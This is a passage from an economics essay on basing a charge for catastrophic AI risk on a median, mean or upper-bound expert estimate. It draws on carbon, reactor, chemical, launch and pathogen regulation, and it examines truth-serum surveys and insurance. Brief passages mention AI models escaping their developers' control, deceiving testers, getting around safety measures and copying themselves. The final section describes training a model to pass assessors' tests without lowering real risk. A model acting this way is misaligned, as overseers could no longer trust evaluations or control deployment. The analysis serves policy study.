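| Average | 2.5% | $35.10 |
| 95th percentile | 3% | $64.90 |

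The average at a 3% discount rate was the central value. The group added the 95th percentile to represent the chance that warming does more damage than expected. Switching from the average to the 95th percentile tripled the estimate, but lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplied the average by more than seven. The percentile left out some uncertainty because the group kept most of each model as its builders had designed it. If all three models underestimated the damage, the true damage could easily be above the 95th percentile.

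The group promised to revise the values as the science improved, and newer versions of the models soon raised them. EPA's *Climate Change* page gives the 2013 results, which put the average for 2015 at $39 and the 95th percentile at $116, still three times the average. After adjusting for inflation, the average was about 50% higher than the 2010 forecast for the same year.

Later changes were much larger. The first Trump administration used a value of around $5, mainly because it counted only damage inside the United States and discounted the future more heavily, according to Living on Earth's *Trump Ignores Social Cost of Carbon*. The Biden administration counted worldwide damage again and used a central value of $51 in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021). In 2023 the EPA raised this to $190, using new models and a 2% discount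 rate. The second Trump administration revoked the $190 value in May 2025, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

All of these central values were averages, yet they changed nearly 40-fold between administrations. That is more than the 14-fold difference between charges based on the median and the 95th percentile in the earlier AI example. A law that specified the base estimate but let each president decide whose lives to count and how to discount them would leave most of the charge undecided.

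Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) ended the use of the $190 estimate. Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, repeated the president's complaints about "logical deficiencies", weak science, politicization and the lack of a basis in legislation. Argus Media reported that the budget office expected agencies to need such estimates in "few to none" of their decisions, because the uncertainties were "too great". Where a law requires an estimate, agencies are to do only the minimum it requires and count only domestic effects, unless the law requires otherwise.

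According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress questioned whether the method behind the estimates followed federal guidance, while others worried that outdated estimates understated the benefits of cutting emissions. The working group had published a wide range of estimates partly to be open about its uncertainty, but opponents could still cite that uncertainty as a reason to drop them.

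Leaving a damage out of a cost-benefit analysis has the same effect as valuing it at zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the vehicle standards based on it. Officials said this would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, points out that the figure includes none of the standards' benefits, and that by one of the agency's own calculations the repeal could cost billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the net cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. A government that disliked an AI charge could similarly point to the experts' disagreement and declare catastrophic AI risk too uncertain to price.

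### Britain's target-based price

Britain also began with estimates of damage. In 2002 officials recommended valuing carbon at £70 per ton, within a range of £35 to £140. The £70 figure equals about £19 per ton of carbon dioxide. A review for the government in 2005 found that published estimates differed by a factor of at least 1,000. In 2009 officials stopped using damage to value carbon in most policy decisions and instead used the price needed to meet the emissions targets Parliament had set.

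To find such a price, analysts list the ways of cutting emissions, rank them by cost per ton, and work up the list until the cuts are large enough. The price is the cost per ton of the last measure needed. Parliament adopted a target of net-zero emissions in 2019, and officials issued values in 2021 that were roughly three times the old ones. The central value for 2021 was £245 a ton, with a range of 50% on either side. The range did not reflect uncertainty about how bad climate change might be, because the calculation no longer included climate damage.

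The same method could price AI risk. Suppose this year's training runs would together add a risk of 30 in a million, and the legislature decides to allow 10 in a million. Suppose also that developers could take three safety measures.

| Measure | Risk removed, in a million | Cost per one-in-a-million removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | $0.5 billion |
| B | 12 | $2 billion |
| C | 10 | $6 billion |

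Measures A and B are enough to meet the target, so the charge should be just over $2 billion for each one-in-a-million of added risk. Nobody has to put a value on human life to calculate this. With the $8,200 trillion harm from the earlier example, a charge based on damage would be $8.2 billion for the same added risk, and developers would also take measure C. If that valuation is right, the legislature chose too weak a target.

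The harder problem is that a limit on AI risk would apply to the disputed probability itself, whereas Britain could measure what it was limiting. Officials can work out a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, and people who disagree about climate damage still agree about the tons emitted. A sceptic who thinks every risk in the table is 100 times too high would say that the runs already meet the target and that the right charge is zero. A government could instead set the target in something measurable, such as the total computing power used for training, but a developer would then save money by computing less, not by being more careful.

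### Nuclear reactors

In the 1950s, American regulators used cautious assumptions to put an upper bound on the consequences of certain hypothetical reactor accidents, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). No method existed for estimating the overall risk until the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975.

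The Reactor Safety Study broke each possible accident into a chain of failures, such as a pump stopping and its backup not starting, and multiplied their probabilities. It reported medians, and its median chance of a core melt was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The upper bound was about six times as high.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis's group couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Widening the uncertainty leaves the median unchanged but greatly changes the mean. The table assumes that the estimates are lognormal, as in the earlier examples, and the wider bound in its second row is invented.

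| Upper bound (95th percentile) | Median chance of a core melt per year | Mean chance of a core melt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times the median | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 30 times the median | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

In 1982 the NRC proposed that a large core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year. A reactor with the wider bound would easily meet that goal if the regulator used its median, but miss it badly if the regulator used its mean. In March 1979, when American reactors had run for only several hundred years in total, the core of one at Three Mile Island partly melted. One accident is weak evidence about the true rate, but it cast some doubt on the estimate of one in 20,000.

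Means replaced medians in the years after the accident. In October 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed limits on the expected values of the risks, partly because a weighted average takes some account of uncertainty. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, also proposed using means in 1981. It added that if regulators preferred more conservative estimates, they should raise the limits to match. In its final 1986 policy, the NRC adopted means for comparing a plant's risk with the agency's safety goals, on the grounds that means were customary in cost-benefit analysis and correct for comparing risks of death.

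The industry's support for means is a little surprising, since a median would usually have been lower. It presumably thought the likely alternative was an upper bound. Its point about the limits also applies to a charge, because a legislature could switch from the median to the mean and then cancel the effect by choosing a lower value per life.

The advisory committee also proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. If the coefficient is an exponent, which is the natural way to give large accidents more weight, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 4,000 separate deaths. Human extinction would count about 96 times as heavily as the same number of separate deaths, and the median charge in the AI example would rise from $4.1 billion to about $390 billion. The NRC left the coefficient out of its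 own proposal. The coefficient does at least apply the aversion to catastrophe openly, to the value of the harm, without changing the probability.

Another of the committee's ideas would suit AI better. For each risk, it proposed a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. If a plant's risk fell between the two, its operator would have to make any improvement that was worth its cost. An AI regulator could ban runs above a limit and charge for the risk below it, so that a very dangerous run could not go ahead just because its developer could afford the charge.

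The NRC's goals also allow a comparison between the training run in the example and a reactor. For a person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' accident risk was about one in 2,000 a year, so the limit is about one in two million. The training run would add that much risk on the median estimate and more than three times as much on the mean estimate. But the reactor limit applies to people living nearby, while the training run would put 8.2 billion people at the same risk. A charge rises in proportion to the number of people exposed, which a limit on individual risk does not take into account.

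### The nuclear indemnity fee

Unlike these goals, the fee under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 cost reactor owners money directly. In return, the government promised to cover up to $500 million of damage from an accident, above what private insurers would pay.

The fee was $30 a year for each 1,000 kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce, or $90,000 for a reactor of 3,000 megawatts. If an accident would use up the government's whole $500 million of cover, $90,000 equals the expected annual cost at a probability of about one in 5,600 per year. Congress had no estimate of that probability in 1957, 18 years before the Reactor Safety Study. By that study's median estimate, the fee was more than three times the expected cost of the cover, even if every core melt did the full $500 million of damage. Because the fee was the same however carefully an owner ran the reactor, it still gave operators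 no reason to prevent a core melt.

In 1975 Congress decided to phase out most of the government's cover and make reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any of their plants, rather than adjust the fee once better estimates existed. Each owner now has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, but they pay their share only after an accident.

Trout wants AI fees to reflect risk, but also recommends basing them on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This could easily repeat the mistake. If the survey asks only how dangerous a model of a given size is, two developers with equally large training runs will pay the same fee, even if their precautions differ greatly. To reward care, the scheme would need fees calculated for individual developers, which Trout also mentions.

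### Cancer-causing chemicals

The EPA has used an upper bound for chemicals since the 1970s. It expresses a chemical's potency as the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Under its 2005 guidelines, scientists typically estimate the dose that gives an extra 10% of animals or workers a tumour, take the lower confidence limit of that dose, and draw a straight line from there down to zero:

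potency = 0.1 / lower limit of the 10% dose

Suppose the best estimate of the 10% dose is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the lower limit is 10. The lower limit gives a potency of 0.01, so a person who takes in 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram every day has a calculated risk of one in a million. The best estimate would give a risk of one in two million. Most of the caution comes from assuming a straight line, since a chemical that causes tumours at high doses may cause none at low ones. The agency has acknowledged that the true risk may be as low as zero.

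The EPA chose this method to avoid underestimating a risk to the public when scientists couldn't determine the effects of low doses. Critics have objected ever since, as Nichols and Zeckhauser did, that such estimates exaggerate some risks far more than others.

Later evidence has moved the estimates in both directions. In 2011 the EPA cut its estimate of the risk from breathing methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, by a factor of nearly 50. In 2016 it raised its estimate for ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, about 30-fold after studying the health records of exposed workers. The old ethylene oxide figure was an upper bound only under the data and model used to produce it. If a regulator based an AI charge on the 95th percentile of today's expert estimates, later evidence could likewise push the estimate above that figure.

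Regulators use these potencies to set pollution limits and make decisions about cleaning up contaminated land, often with a target such as a one-in-a-million lifetime risk. An exaggerated estimate does no harm if the exposure still meets the target. But any exaggeration would increase a charge based on the estimate.

### Rocket launches

Launch companies come closer to paying an amount based on an official estimate of catastrophic risk. Before a launch, an American company must have enough insurance to cover the "maximum probable loss" to outsiders. The current rule, *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR), defines this as the largest loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. The threshold is one in 100,000 for losses involving government property or government staff who work on launches.

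The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the loss for each launch. The FAA's *Report to Congress* (2017) describes how it used to do this. Analysts estimated how many unsheltered people falling debris would hit, multiplied that number by 1.5 to allow for fires and collapsing buildings, and valued each casualty at $3 million. They then added 50% to the total for property damage. If debris would hit 10 people, the result was 15 casualties and a loss of $67.5 million. The method gave cautious figures, but it didn't consider how likely the accident was, and the results often didn't match the actual risks.

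In 2015 the FAA switched to simulating thousands of accidents, each with its own probability. The results below are invented to show how the new method works.

| Casualties | Chance of exactly this many, in 100 million | Chance of this many or more, in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |

One in ten million is the same as 10 in 100 million, so the maximum probable loss is 30 casualties, or $90 million before adding property. The expected loss, averaged over every possible outcome, is only about $19. An insurer would charge more than $19 to cover its costs and the capital it holds, but its price depends little on the FAA's threshold. The upper bound determines how much money must be available after an accident, and the insurer decides what the company pays for that cover. A government could do the same for AI, using an upper bound to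 set how much cover a developer must hold and the mean to set the charge.

Officials chose one in ten million so that launch companies would have to carry some insurance. They explained in the Federal Register (1996) that safety rules at government launch sites already kept the chance of hurting a member of the public to about one in a million, so a threshold of one in a million would have made the maximum probable loss zero. Officials didn't believe Congress had intended to require no insurance, so they picked a threshold low enough to produce "a reasonable and measurable amount". In the table above, a threshold of one in a million would likewise reduce the requirement from $90 million to nothing.

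Companies now want the looser threshold. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group drawn from the industry, argued in *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024) that officials had set the stricter threshold by working backwards from the insurance they wanted, without using actuarial science. That fairly describes the 1996 explanation. The committee also reported the FAA's view that today's missions would probably still need some insurance under a threshold of one in a million, which weakens the original reason for the stricter figure.

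Another of the committee's arguments is much weaker. About 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public, which the committee called "some statistical justification" for the change. But the chance of 1,000 launches without such an injury would be 99.9% if the risk per launch were one in a million, and 99.99% if it were one in ten million. The record therefore can't be used to tell which risk is right, and AI developers who cite a few hundred safe training runs will have the same problem.

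The value per casualty has also been disputed. To be cautious, the FAA set it at $3 million in 1988, when juries were often awarding about $1 million for a death. Prices have more than doubled since then. Researchers the FAA hired in 2015 suggested roughly doubling the figure, but the committee wanted to keep it, partly because it considered the probability threshold cautious enough already. It makes sense to judge the value and the threshold together, since the required insurance depends on both, but outsiders have trouble doing so because the FAA refused to give the committee full access to its contractor's reports.

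A launch company never has to buy more than $500 million of insurance, or more than it can get at a reasonable cost, and the committee says that requirements are often around $100 million. The government promises to pay claims above the insured amount, subject to approval by Congress, up to a ceiling that was about $3 billion in 2016. SpaceNews reported that Congress has extended this promise through September 2028. The company pays no fee for the promise, so it pays nothing for the risk of the rarest and worst accidents, which is what a charge on AI risk is meant to prevent.

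A fixed probability threshold would also work badly for extinction, because the outcome is so large and indivisible. Based on the researchers' answers, the training run in the example adds a risk of 0.5 in a million using the median, 1.6 using the mean and 7 using the 95th percentile. At a threshold of one in ten million, all three would require cover for the full $8,200 trillion, which is more money than exists. At one in a million, the mean and the 95th percentile would still require it, but the median would require no cover. A small change in the estimate could therefore move the required cover from zero to the full amount.

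### Research on pandemic pathogens

Some virologists alter dangerous viruses to learn what would let the viruses spread between people. In 2011 a team led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam announced that it had made a bird flu virus that passed between ferrets through the air. A laboratory worker could catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated this risk in 2014. From records of past accidents, they put the chance that someone in a high-security laboratory becomes infected at about 0.2% per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that the infection would spread widely. For each year that one laboratory does the work, they estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic and between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths.

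Fouchier replied in 2015 that these records were of little use for judging the risk at a laboratory like the one in Rotterdam, with its vaccinated staff, extra barriers and plans for isolating anyone exposed. Fouchier allowed for each precaution and concluded that a pandemic would occur less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the risk is more than three million times as high.

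A pandemic at the mild end of their range would kill about 20 million people. At $1 million per life, the harm is $20 trillion.

| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per year | Charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | $600 |
| Fouchier, with a floor for error | 1 in 10 million | $2 million |
| Mean of Fouchier and the lowest Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate | 1 in 20,000 | $1 billion |
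| Lipsitch and Inglesby, lowest estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion |

The second row follows the method of Ord and colleagues. It assumes a one-in-1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and a one-in-10,000 risk if it is. Multiplying several small probabilities gives the right answer only if the precautions fail independently, but one badly trained worker or faulty procedure could defeat several at once. So a much larger chance of a flaw would be reasonable. Even the amount in the second row would be a noticeable cost for a laboratory, and the amount in the third would end the work.

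In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed putting a price on the risk from this research. One option was to require laboratories to buy liability insurance, which would leave insurers to estimate the danger. The other was for a panel of experts to estimate the expected harm from each project, and for the project's funder to pay that amount on top of the grant. A funder would then support risky work only if it was worth the full cost, and a laboratory could win more grants by finding a safer way to answer the same question.

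No government has adopted the proposal. The United States stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and ordered another halt in May 2025 while officials wrote a new policy. None of these steps required officials to choose publicly between Fouchier's estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and officials reviewing a single project could approve or reject it without stating a probability.

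### Which cases resemble AI?

| Case | Statistic | What it determines | Has evidence narrowed the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American carbon values | Mean, with a 95th percentile beside it | Cost-benefit analyses | Only partly |
| British carbon values | Cost of meeting a target | Cost-benefit analyses | Not needed for damage |
| Reactor safety goals | Mean, after earlier medians | Safety standards | Yes |
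| Nuclear indemnity fee | None | A yearly payment | Not applicable |
| Chemicals | Upper confidence limit | Pollution limits and clean-ups | For some substances |
| Rocket launches | Loss at a fixed probability | Compulsory insurance | For debris, but not for the rarest accidents |
| Pathogen research | None agreed | Case-by-case approval | Very little |

Only the nuclear fee and the launch rules made companies spend money on cover for a catastrophe. Congress set the nuclear fee without an estimate of the risk, and officials picked the launch threshold because it gave a sensible amount of insurance. Regulators worked hardest on the statistic for carbon and reactor safety, where no payment depended on it. A charge based on a disputed probability of catastrophe would therefore be new, and its designers shouldn't assume that companies would accept a charge based on a mean as calmly as the nuclear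 industry accepted a safety goal based on one.

The estimates improved most where large accidents are combinations of small, frequent events. For example, pumps and valves fail every year, and engineers can test how rocket debris falls. But better science may not be enough, because the official estimate of the harm from carbon emissions has changed mostly with decisions about how much to count harm to foreigners and future generations.

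Pathogen research is the closest match to AI. In both, the worst outcome is global, has no undisputed precedent from that cause, and would exceed what any insurer could pay. The people who know most about the precautions also tend to want to do the work. But in pathogen research, both sides of the debate could start their estimates from records of laboratory infections. Less evidence is available for AI, though regulators could collect similar records of models that escape their developers' control, deceive their testers or get around a safety measure.

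Such records could make the choice of base estimate matter less, even if experts still disputed how likely an incident is to become a catastrophe. Suppose experts disagree by a typical factor of 10 about how often serious incidents happen, and independently by a factor of 10 about how likely an incident is to become a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives estimates of catastrophic risk that typically vary by a factor of about 26. If those estimates are lognormal, their mean is about 200 times their median. If good records settled how often serious incidents happen, the mean would be only about 14 times the median.

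## How would developers respond to each choice?

A developer's effort on safety depends less on the size of its charge than on how much that effort lowers the charge. In the dollar example, the charge on the training run would be $4.1 billion under the median, $13.3 billion under the mean and $57.4 billion under the 95th percentile. A safeguard that halved every expert's estimate of the run's risk would save the developer $2.05 billion, $6.6 billion or $28.7 billion respectively, and the developer would buy it if it cost less than the saving.

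Suppose three safeguards are available, and each halves whatever risk remains. Safeguard A costs $1.5 billion, B costs $2.5 billion and C costs $6 billion.

| Base estimate | Safeguards bought | Risk left | Cost of safeguards plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A | 1/2 | $3.6 billion |
| Mean | A and B | 1/4 | $7.3 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | A and B | 1/4 | $9.5 billion |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | A, B and C | 1/8 | $17.2 billion |

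If the charge is based on the median, a developer that buys A still faces a charge of $2.05 billion. B would remove only half of that, so the developer won't pay $2.5 billion for it. If the researchers' mean is the right estimate, society loses, because B would prevent $3.3 billion of expected harm. Basing the charge on the 95th percentile leads to the opposite mistake, because the developer spends $6 billion on C, which by that estimate prevents only $1.7 billion of expected harm.

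If the run is worth $20 billion, a developer facing a charge of $57.4 billion still goes ahead by using all three safeguards. They cut the risk to an eighth of its original level and bring the developer's total cost down to $17.2 billion. This outcome requires that the safeguards exist and that the experts believe they work.

### Which experts does the evidence persuade?

Evidence rarely changes every expert's estimate by the same proportion. In a hypothetical panel of 100 experts, 40 put the total risk at 1%, 20 at 5%, 30 at 26% and 10 at 70%. The panel's median, mean and 95th percentile are the same as in the survey of AI researchers. Each expert initially puts the risk from the run at 1/100,000 of their total, and lowers that estimate if the developer's evidence convinces them that the run is safer. The table shows how much the developer saves when the evidence convinces only one group.

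| Who changes their mind | Median | Mean | Ambiguity-averse figure | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 most worried, from 70% to 26% | $0 | $3.6 billion | $10.1 billion | $36.1 billion |
| The 30 at 26%, who move to 5% | $0 | $5.2 billion | $4.1 billion | $0 |
| The 20 at 5%, who move to 1% | $3.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |

A developer whose charge was based on the 95th percentile would study whatever frightens the ten most worried people. If the charge were based on the median, the developer would look for evidence that reassures people with moderate estimates. In neither case would the developer fund research that persuades only the 30 experts whose estimate is 26%, although that evidence lowers the average estimate the most.

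A charge based on a percentile also changes in sudden jumps. Under the 95th percentile, persuading the first four of the ten most worried experts saves nothing, but persuading the fifth saves $36.1 billion. Under the mean, persuading each of the ten saves $361 million.

If no evidence would satisfy those ten, a charge based on the 95th percentile would still be $57.4 billion even if a safeguard convinced the other 90 people on the panel. The upper bound therefore gives developers either the strongest incentive or none, depending on whether about ten people are open to evidence.

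### Charges that no single developer can change

We have assumed so far that assessors look at each run separately. A cheaper scheme would take the total risk from a general survey and assign a fixed share of it to every run of a given size. Suppose a developer then halves the risk of its own run, and every expert in the survey notices. The median estimate of the total risk falls from 5% to 4.999975%, which saves the developer $20,500, compared with $2.05 billion if its run were assessed separately. The saving is about $66,000 if the charge is based on the mean and $287,000 if it is based on the 95th percentile.

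This is in effect a flat levy. Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can change behaviour only if it falls on something the payer can still reduce. A developer can reduce a flat levy by training fewer or smaller models, but not by training them more carefully. The choice of base estimate then affects how many runs take place but has almost no effect on how safe each one is.

In the 2025 study of regulation by insurance, Trout illustrates the same distinction with drivers, who can drive fewer miles or drive each mile more carefully. Trout thinks crude prices could still do some good in AI, because competition probably leads companies to release products too quickly and too widely. Trout expects the worst effect on care from schemes like the American fund for oil-spill damage, which is funded mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout bases this prediction on theory and common sense,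 not on a count of spills.

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the country's commercial reactors, charges according to how carefully each plant is run. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the results to rate each plant and adjust its premium. An AI regulator could likewise use a survey to set the charge for an ordinary run, then adjust it for a particular run using inspectors' ratings. A rating of one half would restore the full saving of $2.05 billion if the charge were based on the median, or $28.7 billion if it were based on the 95th percentile.

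### Trout's indemnity fee

Inspectors would still know less than the people who build the models. In 2024, Trout proposed the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which would try to learn what developers know by asking them. Any developer that trains a model above a set level of effective compute would have to join, and the fee for each training run would also depend on effective compute.

An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would put a value on various disasters. It would get the probabilities by surveying public and private experts, including the developers who pay the fee. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer that had skipped the last survey couldn't train a new frontier model, and one that had answered several in a row might get a small discount.

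A typical question would be how likely a given disaster is within a given time for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Trout expects developers to learn from such questions which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. That seems too hopeful for a single developer, because a fee based on computing power alone wouldn't reward it for being careful. The industry as a whole would have a reason to pay for research that lowers next year's answers, but each company would prefer the others to pay.

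Trout's remedy is to spend the fees on matching developers' contributions to safety research. The matching formula, called quadratic financing, favours projects with many backers. In the usual version, a project that receives $1 million from each of five developers ends up with $25 million, while one that receives $5 million from a single developer gets no matching funds.

Including developers in the survey lets them reveal how dangerous they think their work is without handing over the details of a model, which might be a security risk. But a company that pays more when it reports more danger has a reason to understate that danger.

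### The Bayesian Truth Serum

To get honest answers, Trout would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each person picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. The score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

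Suppose a panel of experts is asked whether a run adds more than a one-in-a-million risk. Those who think it does expect half the panel to say yes, while those who don't expect only a fifth to say yes. Each group knows roughly what the other predicts.

| Expert's honest answer | Share they expect to say yes | Average prediction they expect | Score they expect for yes | Score they expect for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
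| Yes | 50% | 32% | +0.46 | −0.24 |
| No | 20% | 24% | −0.18 | +0.09 |

Both kinds of expert expect to earn more by telling the truth. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who holds a view tends to believe that everyone else underestimates how common it is.

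This assumption may not hold for experts on AI risk, because they have seen published surveys of one another's views. If everyone predicts that 35% will say yes, and 35% do, both answers score zero, so respondents gain nothing by answering honestly. Trout recognizes this problem and would bar participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. But experts would still know about the large surveys that already exist.

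The Truth Serum also has practical limits. It works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods. A regulator would have to offer ranges, such as "1 to 10 in a million", and then choose a number to represent the top range. If 5% of experts choose "above 100 in a million", treating that as 100 adds $41 billion to a mean charge, and treating it as 1,000 adds $410 billion. In its original form, the method also needs a large panel. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to chatbots, answering honestly can be the best strategy in a finite group if the group is large enough, but the size needed depends on beliefs that the organiser can't know.

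Experiments have tested the method with small sums of money. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. Those who could also win $25 for a high Truth Serum score claimed to recognise fewer invented items than people in the control groups, even when they were paid to exaggerate.

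Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, had thousands of people toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been 50% tails. The reported share was 43% without the Truth Serum and 47% with it, so some people still lied even though the bonus for a top score was 50 cents, ten times the most that anyone could earn from heads.

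It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* objects that most such experiments told people that honesty would pay, without explaining the formula. One of Weaver and Prelec's studies partly answers this objection. Participants who were paid without an explanation claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores. But a developer with billions of dollars at stake would hire someone to study the formula.

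### Developers with something to gain

On a panel of 100, a developer that privately agrees with the 16.2% mean but reports zero lowers the mean by 0.162 percentage points and saves $133 million on the example run. Trout suggests raising the Truth Serum payments dramatically to outweigh such gains. A prize in the same proportion as the one in the coin experiment would be $1.3 billion, which might still not be enough. Under the median or the 95th percentile, one false answer on a large panel usually changes nothing, so the prize could be much smaller.

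Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee, so that the answer affects only its rivals' fees. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because developers could all save money by agreeing to give low answers, but each would do better by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees.

If the charge is based on the mean estimate, this could replace one kind of dishonesty with a worse one. Suppose five of the 100 respondents are developers who all believe the risk is 16.2%. If they agree to report zero, each saves about $540 million per run. If each reports 100% to hurt the others, each pays about $2.8 billion more per run. Four such answers would leave the example panel's median and 95th percentile unchanged.

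Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. If regulators catch one agreement in five, the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion per company to outweigh a saving of $540 million on a single run. Some evidence suggests that collusion would be a problem. In an experiment on peer prediction, a related method, online participants who played many rounds soon settled on dishonest answers that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) proves that honest reporting in peer prediction can withstand colluding groups only up to a certain size. Trout wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts, which would help keep colluding groups small.

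Even a truth serum that worked perfectly wouldn't settle which estimate to base the fee on, because Trout doesn't specify whether to use the mean of the answers, their median or some other summary.

### What economic models predict

Developers may also sincerely believe that their systems are safer than other people think. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer who is more optimistic than society. The developer can first release a system to a limited number of users, learn something about its dangers, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it.

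In the model, making the developer pay after the harm doesn't work, because an optimist expects the bill to be small. A developer who shared the sceptics' 0.12%, for example, would expect to owe only $98 million for the run, even if it could pay for any disaster. A charge collected in advance is the same whatever the developer believes. The ideal charge for each user in the final release is

charge = N × E(society) + [E(society) − E(developer)]

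N is the number of other people at risk, and each E is the harm that society or the developer expects one person to suffer. The term in square brackets corrects for the developer's optimism about its own share of the harm. When millions of people are at risk, that term is tiny, so the regulator hardly needs to know what the developer believes.

Testing is harder to correct because an optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it wants to test on more people than society would. The correction requires a further adjustment that depends on the developer's private beliefs. Because the formula charges optimists more, a developer would pretend to be pessimistic. In Trout's survey, the same developer would gain by pretending to be optimistic.

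Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should limit the size of the test and then approve or ban the system based on the results. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome, even when developers hide their beliefs and can't pay for all the harm. The proof takes society's estimate of the risk as given, so it can't help a government choose between a mean and a median. It also assumes that withdrawing a system after the test ends the harm, which may not be true of a system that can copy itself. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a charge alone to control testing.

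### What insurance has done in practice

The field evidence on paying for risk in advance comes mostly from pollution. Trout's 2025 study cites research showing that companies without the assets to pay for environmental damage take less care to avoid it, and that compulsory insurance can help. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm, but insurance against small, frequent pollution has had a weak effect and has sometimes made companies more careless.

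One likely reason is that insurers pay more attention when they could lose a lot on one customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Trout warns against a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of broad cover, and argues that a few leading developers should instead have to buy $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophes.

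Even so, premiums would be small next to the charges discussed here. Trout estimates that insurers would want up to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At that rate, a $300 million policy would cost $30 million a year. Halving the premium would save $15 million, compared with $2.05 billion for halving the median charge. Insurers would therefore have to influence developers mainly through inspections and conditions on cover. Many insurers already refuse to sell cyber insurance to companies that lack basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

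*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours an industry mutual like Dattani's, and points to the one that nuclear operators own. In a mutual, each company would lose money if another had an accident. In Trout's review, most prominent cases of insurers improving safety involved mutuals, partly because members understand one another's business and can press careless members to improve.

Insurance can also reward the wrong kind of effort, because a liability insurer saves money when its customer becomes harder to hold liable, as well as when the customer causes less harm. Trout describes critics' examples of insurers that encouraged box-ticking or hiding information, and considers legal manoeuvring the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail.

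### Lowering the estimate but not the risk

Faivre and Cen warn that if a tax exempts systems with good benchmark scores, companies may pass the tests while doing little to reduce the danger. A developer could respond to a risk charge in the same way. Suppose it can spend $500 million on training its model to do well in the assessors' tests, which halves every expert's estimate but leaves the risk unchanged. This is cheaper than any of the three real safeguards, so the developer does it first. The charge is then too low to justify one of the safeguards the developer would otherwise have bought.

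| Base estimate | Safeguards bought without gaming | Safeguards bought with gaming | Real risk left with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | A | None | All of it |
| Mean | A and B | A | 1/2 |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | A, B and C | A and B | 1/4 |

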